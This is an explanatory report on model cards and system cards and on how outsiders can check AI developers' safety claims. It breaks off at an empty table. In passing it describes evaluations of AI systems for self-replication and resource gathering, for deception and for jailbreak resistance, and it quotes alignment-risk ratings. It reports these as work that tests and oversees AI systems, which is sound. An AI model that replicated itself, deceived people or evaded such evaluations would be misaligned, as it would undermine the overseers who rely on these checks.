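# Model cards and system cards: how to tell whether an AI developer's safety claims can be checked

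## What datasheets, model cards and system cards are

AI developers publish model cards and system cards alongside their models to describe what a model is for, which tests they ran, what the results were and, for the most capable models, why they consider the model safe enough to release. The model card began in 2018 as a proposal for one or two pages of error rates and warnings. System cards came later and cover a model along with its safeguards and the product around it. By 2026 some system cards ran to hundreds of pages. California's SB 53 now requires a report when a developer deploys a frontier model, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must submit a separate report to the European Commission.

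The developer writes the card, usually picks the tests, and has an interest in the results. Many of the people who rely on the card could not repeat those tests. A safety claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, behaves acceptably, has adequate safeguards or is safe enough to release. In this report, a claim is checkable if some stated observation would show it to be false and a named party other than the developer could make that observation. Some claims in the earliest cards met that standard fairly well, mostly because they concerned small models and public test data.

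### Records for datasets

A machine learning model gets much of its behaviour from its training data. In the 2010s, developers released datasets and models with little record of what they contained or what uses they were fit for. A company could train a face classifier on somebody else's photographs and sell it to an employer or a police force without ever learning which groups of people were missing from the photographs. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered while using commercial face recognition systems that they failed to detect her face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, and found that they were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

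That result was among the reasons Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, gave for borrowing a habit from electronics. Every electronic component, however simple, comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a small flaw in one capacitor can upset a whole circuit. They wanted the same for data: a document describing how a dataset was made, what it contains and what people should use it for. Their questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset:

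- motivation (who made it, for what purpose, with whose money)
- composition (what each item is, how many there are, what is missing, whether individuals are identifiable)
- collection process (how the makers obtained the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented)
- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling
- uses, including tasks for which nobody should use the dataset
- distribution
- maintenance (who looks after it, and how users learn of errors)

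The questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" were tested for about a year, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in their own section, so the paper spreads them among the other sections. On lawyers' advice, it also replaces questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about the relevant facts. This second change made the answers easier to check, because people in a dataset's photographs can contradict a claim that they were notified in particular words, whereas a claim of legal compliance is a judgement.

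Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to make dataset creators reflect and to give users enough information to choose well. Datasheets were not meant for checking claims, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

Related proposals appeared within months. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which can record details such as the native language or socioeconomic status of the text's labellers. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) proposed in *FactSheets* that the supplier of an AI service fill in a declaration covering the whole service, which may combine many models. They modelled it on the declarations of conformity that suppliers in telecommunications and transport issue for their own products.

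### Model cards

The model card applies the same idea to the trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every released model come with a short record in nine sections. Researchers at Google posted the first version of the paper in October 2018 and presented the final one at a conference in January 2019.

The card starts with model details (who built the model, when, which version and what type it is) and intended use, which includes uses the developer considers out of scope. The factors section lists the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary, and the metrics section gives the performance measures the developer chose and why. Evaluation data and training data each have a section. The quantitative analyses section contains the results, and the card ends with ethical considerations, followed by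 caveats and recommendations.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly proposes that developers break results down by group, because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of 900 photographs of one group and on 30% of 100 photographs of another. Its overall error rate is only 4.8%. The paper calls for results for single characteristics, such as age or gender, and for their intersections, such as older women. It illustrates the need for intersectional results with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done so because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs, so neither total showed that Black women were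 missing.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted the test data to include datasets that third parties can obtain, and one of their aims was to make cards "statistically accurate and verifiable". They were more lenient about training. If the training data was proprietary, they asked only for basic facts about which groups it covers, and they did not expect companies to reveal private training techniques. Developers have since relied heavily on this leniency.

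### The smile detector's card

One of the paper's two example cards describes a classifier that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Its developers first trained it to recognise faces and then adjusted it for smiles, using CelebA, a public collection of photographs of celebrities. The classifier gives each face a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a smile. The card contains four error rates, which are easy to confuse:

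- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the classifier labels as smiling.
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

All four rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14. A false discovery rate of 0.14 would mean that 14 of every 100 faces the classifier labels as smiling are not smiling. The developers calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrap resampling. They drew many random samples from their test results, recalculated the rates for each sample, and looked at how much the rates varied. Charts show the rates by age, by gender and by the two combined. Older men have a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups. Men overall have a higher false negative rate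 than women, so the classifier misses more of their smiles.

A user who wants to test the card could go through it as follows.

| Statement | What the user needs | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| All four error rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14 | The classifier and CelebA's public test photographs | An overall rate clearly outside that range |
| The false discovery rate is much higher for older men | The same, plus CelebA's age and gender labels | A rate for older men close to that of other groups |
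| The classifier is unsuitable for detecting emotion | Photographs with a separate record of what people felt | Smile labels that track those feelings closely |
| The developers trained it on CelebA's training photographs | The developers' own records | Records of other data, which a user cannot normally see |
| The developers intended it for fun applications and younger audiences | Nothing a user could measure | No test result |

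A user who can run the classifier can fully check the claims in the first two rows, but the check depends on exact definitions. In the first version of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues described the false discovery and false omission rates as the fraction of predictions "incorrect out of all of the predictions made", which is the overall error rate. Someone who took that description literally would calculate the wrong number and might wrongly conclude that the card contains an error. Mitchell and colleagues reworded the passage for the final version, but the new wording is also muddled.

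A user can confirm only a set of error rates on pictures of celebrities, so passing the test would show little about how the model performs on photographs that look different. Annotators assigned CelebA's age and gender labels by appearance, choosing between two genders and two age groups. The card gives no results by race or skin type, where Buolamwini had found faults in the commercial systems, and it lists this omission among its caveats.

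The paper's other example, a card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, is harder to check from outside. The classifier was trained on proprietary data and tested on artificial sentences in which the testers swapped words for different identities. The first version did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card needs updating with every release, since a card that described version 1 accurately would be wrong about version 5.

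"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standards are unlikely to be tight enough soon to prevent misleading results. It recommends outside audits and adversarial testing alongside cards. Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers left to choose their own metrics may choose flattering ones. But they hoped that if everyone defined each metric precisely enough, customers could reproduce the figures themselves, which would avoid the expense of compulsory third-party testing. That hope is reasonable for a smile detector, but much less so when customers have no access to the test or when running it takes rare expertise.

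### From one model to a whole system

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced the system card in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) because, it said, models seldom work alone. The same sort of image classifier can flag harmful posts or pick posts that a user might enjoy, and a model card for the classifier doesn't show which of these the product uses it for. Meta's pilot system card described how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed.

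*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes a system card that starts with a diagram of all the system's parts, including human reviewers and ordinary software, and links to the model card of each model. The card can also show step by step how the system processes an actual input, and let readers change the input to see how the output changes. System cards were meant for a wider audience than model cards, which were mainly useful to people deciding whether to build with a model, although their inventors hoped that the people affected by it would read them too. Meta wanted anyone with an Instagram account to be able to understand its system cards, and in 2023 it published 22 of them for the recommender systems on its two platforms. These cards explain how a product works but hardly address whether it is dangerous. Meta also worried that too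 much detail would help people attack its systems.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the name differently. In April 2022 it published a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later linked to that document under the file name "system-card". In March 2023 OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which is about 60 pages long. In a footnote, the *GPT-4 System Card* credits model cards, Meta's system cards and the DALL·E 2 document as inspiration, and explains that its analysis often covers safeguards outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

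At the same time, the technical information that had been the core of a model card shrank. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains nothing on the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The system card instead describes the model's dangers, drawing on more than 50 outside experts who tested whether the model would help with weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and much else.

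Some of its claims still resemble those in the smile detector's card. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments, compared with 6.48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An outsider could repeat that test with access to both models and the same settings and toxicity scoring method. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure comes from the company's own evaluations, which nobody can repeat without the prompts and the rules for scoring the answers.

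### Claims that a danger is absent

The GPT-4 card also contains a kind of claim that the 2018 proposals did not cover. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. The conclusion was that the model probably could not yet replicate by itself.

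Testers conclude that a model cannot do something when their attempts to make it do so fail, but they may fail because the model lacks the ability or because they did not try hard enough. Trying to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation. It can include better prompts, more attempts, useful tools, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. ARC did some of this, but it could not fine-tune GPT-4, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI disclosed both facts and added that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge what the model could do. This is the most useful passage about the test because it identifies experiments that could overturn the result, and that no one had run when OpenAI released the model.

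Elicitation also has to account for refusals. A model that refuses to help with a covert propaganda campaign may still be able to run one if someone bypasses its training. To test Claude Opus 5.5 for this ability, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training (*System Card*, 2026).

OpenAI wrote near the end of the GPT-4 card that developers should have to assure sufficient safety above some "safety critical threshold", but did not say where such a threshold might lie. Developers have since written safety frameworks, which are published rules that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The developer picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it would require stronger safeguards. It then tests each new model against that threshold. If the model reaches it, or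 the developer cannot rule this out, the stronger safeguards have to be in place before release.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold called CB-1 for the ability to help make existing chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with expanded safeguards for biology. A user of the smile detector could download some photographs and test the developers' figures in an afternoon. To test whether Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, an outsider would need weapons specialists, probably a version of the model without its safeguards, and an agreed definition of what counts as reaching the threshold.

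Claims of this sort now take up much of a system card. All Things How's news summary, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, reports that Anthropic's April 2026 card for that model is 232 pages long and covers welfare assessments and alignment testing (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) as well as benchmarks and framework checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), users' mental health, whether the models obey restrictions, and whether they deceive people. Developers now write these cards for researchers and policymakers at least as much as for customers. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) still found models hard to compare, because laboratories test different things. They also noted that some of the most important claims have no benchmark behind them, such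 as OpenAI's description of its Astra model as its "most aligned".

The subject of a card has also become harder to define. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a statement about what users can get out of it may be true of only one of them. The names of these documents aren't settled either. In the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an entry of 6 February corrects "model card" to "system card", but an entry four days later refers to the "model card" of the previous Opus model. Below, "model card" means a document giving a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits, and "system card" means a longer document that also covers safeguards and the product, whatever the developer calls it.

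The broadest claims are about catastrophic risk. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, as "low", and refers readers to a separate document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for the reasoning. A risk report argues for a level of risk across several models at once. This one makes its case in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anyone who wants to know what would refute the "low" rating has to read that report, and no single test result is likely to refute it.

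A threshold makes a safety claim easier to check than a word like "low" does, as long as the developer doesn't change the threshold. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing an earlier card in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. It used to cover a model that could significantly help people trying to build one, but now covers only a model that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", which is harder to reach. Anthropic listed the change as a revision in its framework but called it a clarification in the system card. Mowshowitz dismisses the company's reasons for the change, and Anthropic may well have better ones than he allows. But he is right that a model could be above the threshold under the old wording and below it under the new one without any change in what it can do.

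## Finding the card that describes the model in use

Anyone checking a safety claim needs the card for the model they are using, but the product's name may not be enough to find it. Developers sell one model under several names, change a model while keeping its name, and describe new models in short updates to old cards. They do keep lists of their cards, but half of the eight documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in November 2026 were addenda or updates to other cards. For example, someone looking for the GPT-6.1 Terra card would have found an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

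### Identify the version and its safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two forms of one model, share a card dated 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 is generally available, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted customers. Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, also uses Mythos 5.1, although the product's name doesn't identify the model.

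Users who know which configuration they have also need to know which one each result describes. Anthropic states this section by section. It tested Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities, and Fable 5.1 to see what the public would get. The standard tests of harmful requests used Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The model did better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation) includes safety instructions. A company that builds on the model with its own system prompt may not get the better result.

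Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently. In the summary it has "more permissive safeguards", but in the description of the tests it has "no safeguards". If the tests were in fact run with no safeguards, some of the results describe a setup that neither the public nor the vetted customers use.

Sometimes a different model answers the request. When the cybersecurity safeguards on the earlier Claude Fable 5 detected a relevant request, they passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user needed the Opus 4.8 card for those answers. Anthropic accordingly found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

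OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also came in two forms, Instant and Thinking, and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has separate scores for them. In a test built from known jailbreaks, Thinking avoided disallowed content 97.5% of the time and Instant 87.8%. OpenAI reported its deception tests only for Thinking, so the card has no figure for how often Instant misrepresents what it has done.

### Compare the card's date with the release date

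If a developer publishes a card weeks after releasing a model, users have nothing to check in the meantime. OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 card on 11 December 2025, the day it announced the model. The Fable 5.1 card came out in the same week as the model.

Three releases in 2025 were worse, because each model came out without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card only in mid-April, explaining that the release was experimental. In a May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not write a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a short card on 20 August. Before the card appeared, Dan Hendrycks,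 a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

Google's explanation is weak because calling a model experimental doesn't reduce what people can do with it. OpenAI's is better, but "not a frontier model" is a claim about capability, and readers would expect a card to contain the evidence for it.

The cases from 2026 are milder. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners could use the models, a limit OpenAI had set at the US government's request. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. Most users could therefore read a card before they could use the model, but they had to tell two cards apart. xAI has also improved. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. California's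 SB 53 now sets a publication deadline for frontier models, so publishing a card late may also break the law.

A card that seems to be missing may just be hard to find. A July 2026 comparison of card lengths listed no card for Gemini 3.5, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated May.

### Follow the updates back to the base card

The GPT-5.2 card is an update, and in it OpenAI devotes one sentence to its overall approach to safeguards, calling it "largely the same" as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. The web page for OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* links to both. The GPT-5 card is dated 7 August 2025 and the GPT-5.1 addendum 12 November 2025.

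For some claims, the oldest document matters most. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as having reached its "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry, and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards this required. In that card, OpenAI also explains "safe-completions", a training method that judges whether the model's answer is safe instead of sorting users' requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Anyone assessing GPT-5.2's biological safeguards in December therefore had to work from a four-month-old description, and the word "largely" left unclear which parts no longer applied.

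Version numbers are a poor guide to these chains. OpenAI documented the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex in an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card, which was itself an update. The addendum includes OpenAI's usual conversation tests but warns that they don't reflect the real-world risk of a coding model. The next card in the main series, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), compares its model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. But the model's cybersecurity safeguards build on those of GPT-5.3 Codex, so a reader has to follow the Codex cards for the safeguards and the main series for the scores.

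Google DeepMind also splits its information about Gemini 3.5 Flash across cards. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the architecture, training data, known limitations and acceptable uses, and to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) for dangerous capabilities. It reasons that 3.5 Flash is unlikely to reach any of its "critical capability levels" (its name for capability thresholds) because Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none and 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new dangerous abilities by comparison. Google DeepMind ran extra tests on 3.5 Flash only for cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had set off an early warning.

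This is a sensible way to save work, but the safety claim now depends on the comparison between the two models, which an outsider would have to test as well as the original results. The chain has since grown, with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) listing 3.5 Flash as the model's basis and its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) listing 3.6 Flash.

### Ask whether the developer tested the version it shipped

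During training, developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and often start testing before they have the final version. Outside testers may never get the released version, as happened with GPT-4.

The GPT-5.2 and Fable 5.1 cards are fairly clear about which version of the model was tested. OpenAI based its claim that GPT-5.2 does not reach "High" capability in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on tests of final checkpoints. Anthropic used final snapshots "unless otherwise specified", so the reader has to look for the exceptions. The main ones are results from outside testers, who received various versions of the model, and results from the helpful-only variant.

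Gemini 3 Pro is a harder case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model would not give significant help to people with low or medium resources who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company ran its full set of tests for this on a "similar earlier version", and the outside testers also had an earlier version. General tests of ability then showed no "material capability change" in the final model, and a limited set of extra weapons tests gave Google DeepMind no reason to repeat the full set. The conclusion is probably right, but applying the earlier results to the model people actually used depends on the judgement that any change was not material, and a reader can't tell how large a change would have counted.

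The test settings may also differ from the user's:

- OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. The scores should therefore look worse than what a user would see.
- For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. Someone who uses the model at a high setting has no matching safety score.
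- OpenAI (2026) treated most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation for each answer. It tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could affect the risk.

If the claim is about how the product behaves, a test without safeguards is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. The other two substitutions could do either.

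Even a card that matched the model on release day may stop matching it. OpenAI's cards compare new models with the latest versions of older ones, and the company warns that the older models' scores "may vary slightly" from those it first published, but some differences are larger. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided disallowed content in 95.3% of its hard test conversations about violence. In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI gave the same model 87.7% in that category, which it had renamed "gore", and wrote that the underlying evaluation had not changed. On those figures, the failure rate rose from 4.7% to 12.3%. The model may have changed, or OpenAI may have changed how it grades answers, which it says it does over time. The two cards don't contain enough information to tell which, so a user of GPT-5.2 in July could not rely on the December figure.

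### Keep a copy and look for edits

Developers can replace a card without changing its web address, so the simplest protection for readers is to save a copy on the day they rely on it. Web archives may hold older versions, and a text comparison program will list the differences in seconds. If the developer keeps a changelog, any difference it doesn't list is an unannounced edit.

Anthropic first published its card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic revised it on 11 June because it had changed a safeguard that restricts work on developing rival AI models. Requests that triggered the new version of the safeguard went to an Opus model. The revised card describes the new version and keeps details of the original only where they bear on the model's welfare. Anyone who wants to know exactly how the safeguard worked for the first users needs a copy of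 the card from before 11 June.

On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". A copy of the 11 June version that survives on a third party's website confirms the changelog. There, Anthropic (2026) rates the risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body of the card.

The correction matters because in September Anthropic raised its rating for Fable 5.1 from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The uncorrected June summary already gave the risk as "low", which contradicts that account.

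Google's revisions to its cards can be harder to notice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) is dated June and covers one product. The later version, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), is dated 26 August and covers three. A Live Translate user who saw only the August version could easily conclude that the product had gone two months without a card.

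OpenAI labels some of its additions. The web version of the GPT-5.6 card links to a changelog and includes a passage on automated attacks, marked "Added August 3, 2026", that is not in the July PDF. Readers who cite the card should therefore say which version they mean.

Commercial services also watch for changes. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* recorded an edit to the GPT-5.5 card page on 2 August 2026, but OpenAI had only swapped one link to a research publication for another. Most edits may be as minor, so an alert is a reason to compare the old and new texts, not evidence that a developer has weakened a claim. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to log changes in their reports to the European Commission, but this doesn't give the public a changelog for every card.

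### Don't judge a card by its length

The second column below lists the page counts from the July 2026 comparison. Only the Gemini 3 count matches exactly, and it is for a different kind of document.

| Model | Comparison | What the documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 319 pages | 317 numbered pages after the June edits |
| GPT-5.6 | 77 pages | 80 pages in the full card of 9 July, which the comparison predates |
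| Gemini 3 | 26 pages | 26 pages with the cover, but in the separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 | No card found | A card of about seven pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash, published in May |

The count of 319 pages for Claude was already slightly out of date in July, because the card had 317 pages after the edits of 25 June. Zvi Mowshowitz had also given 319 in his June review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The 77 pages for GPT-5.6 must refer to the preview card, because the full card did not yet exist.

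Longer cards tend to cover more. Reviewing the GPT-5.6 preview card in *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called it "a light read" and noted that it lacked a lot of what Anthropic includes. But covering more doesn't necessarily make a card's safety claims easier to check. About 100 of the Fable 5 card's 317 pages go to general benchmarks, the model's own welfare and appendices, one of which lists websites the model could not visit during an exam. Outsiders could repeat some of those benchmarks, but the results are not safety claims. The 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues found so hard to compare total about 476,000 words.

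The Gemini 3.5 Flash card is short partly because so much of its content is in other cards, but the main obstacle to checking it is missing information, not length. Google DeepMind reports the automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 3 Flash, such as −3.9% for text, without the starting figure. It describes these numbers as increases or decreases in performance, yet concludes that the new model is safer, so the −3.9% presumably means fewer violations. The prompts, the grading rules and the two violation rates would help an outsider test that result, and the rates would take up only one line.

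## Picking out the safety claims and asking what would refute them

Someone who has found the right card still has to find the safety claims in it. Developers often put several claims into one sentence and mix test results with the conclusions they draw from them. The paragraph below is about an invented model, Heron 2, but system cards contain many like it:

> Heron 2 is safe to release. It refused 94% of the prompts in our harmful-request test, a clear improvement on Heron 1, and outside experts found no evidence that it gives meaningful help with biological weapons. With our safeguards in place, we consider the remaining risk low.

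### Split the prose into single claims

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. By that definition, the paragraph about Heron 2 contains at least eight claims:

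- Heron 2 refused 94% of the prompts in the test.
- Heron 1 refused fewer.
- The difference makes Heron 2 clearly safer.
- Outside experts tested whether the model helps with biological weapons.
- They found no evidence that it does so to a meaningful degree.
- The safeguards work.
- The remaining risk is low.
- Heron 2 is safe to release.

The developer never writes that the safeguards work, but the judgement that the risk is low depends on that claim. Unstated claims like this one belong on the list, because refuting one weakens the conclusion.

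A safety claim should be read together with its conditions. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe when it handles only text from internal sources and only authorised employees use it. Without those conditions, the claim is much stronger than the one the developer made. A claim that a system is "at least as safe as the previous version" is reassuring only if the previous version was safe, and Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often rely on such comparisons without establishing that it was.

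### Separate results from judgements

A descriptive claim reports what happened in a test, such as "the model refused 94% of these prompts". A normative claim is a judgement that the model is safe enough or its safeguards are adequate, such as "the risk is low". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to decide which papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, should face stricter rules. It treats a claim as normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue that a model is fit for release, that it falls above or below a threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough. The likely use of a claim matters more than the intent behind it. The 94% figure is therefore descriptive in a table of scores, but becomes part of a normative claim when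 the developer offers it as a reason for release.

Readers of a card learn more by separating the number from the conclusion and looking for the reasoning that connects them. Heron's developer goes from "refused 94%" to "safe to release" without explaining why 94% is enough. If Heron 2 received 10,000 such requests a day and behaved as it did in the test, it would comply with 600 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 600 answers contain and who gets them, and the refusal rate doesn't measure either.

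A claim that a model is "below the threshold" is close to a plain report of a result if the threshold is a score on a named test, but much of the claim is judgement if the threshold is "meaningful help".

"The risk is low" is harder still, because "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common ones, including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people is much less likely than one with a 1 in 10 chance of killing ten people, but its expected death toll is 100, compared with 1 for the other. A developer who writes "low" without explanation could mean either the probability or the expected harm.

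People can agree on the probability of a harm and still disagree about whether the risk is low. The philosopher Hansson (2005) calls risk "an essentially value-laden concept": a tourist hoping for sun talks about the risk of rain, while a farmer in a drought calls it a chance. A developer profits from releasing a model, while other people may suffer much of the harm, so they may judge the same probability differently.

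### Find out what a checker would need

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five types. They intended the types for conference papers, but they also fit system cards. They use "alignment reduction" to mean that training reduced some kind of bad behaviour. A red team is a group of people who try to make a model misbehave.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What developers usually withhold |
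|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test | The prompts, the rules for judging and scoring answers, the exact model version | The prompts, the instructions to raters, the reasons for the pass mark |
| Alignment reduction | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | The base model, the training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the test software | The scoring model and the test software |
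| Red-team summary | An outside red team found no help with weapons above the threshold | The test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, the range of the test | The protocol and the reasons for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules, the model version | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
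| Risk-card summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the assessment, the assessors' qualifications, the scoring criteria | Details of the method, and any access for outsiders |

The last column gives the authors' general impression, and individual cards can differ from it. For example, the harmlessness evaluation they describe uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, so anyone can get the prompts. The table is most useful as a list of things to look for in the card and to request from the developer if they are missing.

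### Ask what would count against each claim

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out. Einstein's theory of relativity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it didn't. Popper thought that the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, by contrast, could explain any behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he gave the example of one man who drowns a child and another who risks his life to save one. A psychoanalyst could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither case could count against the theory.

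Popper's test relies on the fact that examples can refute a general statement but can't prove it. One black swan shows that not all swans are white, however many white ones have been seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also quotes him as insisting that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Otherwise, a theory's supporters can decide after seeing an awkward result that it doesn't count.

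Popper may have been unfair to Freud in calling psychoanalysis unfalsifiable. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that Freud said phobias in people with normal sex lives would refute his theory of anxiety neurosis. Many safety claims don't come with a test as good as this, although Freud would also have had to define "normal".

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, brought the idea to AI companies. They urged developers to make "verifiable claims", by which they meant falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. They also asked what different people could check: a user with sensitive documents to translate, a regulator investigating a crash, an academic without a company's computing power. For a claim in a system card, all this comes down to five questions:

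1. Which version of the model does the claim cover, with which safeguards and settings?
2. What did the developer measure, and how did it score the answers?
3. Which result would count against the claim?
4. Who, other than the developer, could obtain that result?
5. What would the developer then have to do?

The question about consequences goes beyond Popper. A physicist whose theory fails can start again, but people may already be using a model when a claim about it fails. If the developer has not said in advance what it would do, it may be tempted to explain the result away.

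Explaining away a bad result is sometimes legitimate, because every test of a claim also relies on other assumptions. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper accepted such explanations because they led to new predictions that could have failed. A developer might respond to a damaging outside test by saying that the testers used an old version of the model. That is a fair defence if the developer lets them repeat the test on the current version. Saying that the test did not reflect real-world risk is a poor defence unless the developer says which test would.

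### Apply the questions to some sentences

The following sentences about Heron 2 run roughly from fully testable to untestable.

| Sentence | What would refute it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
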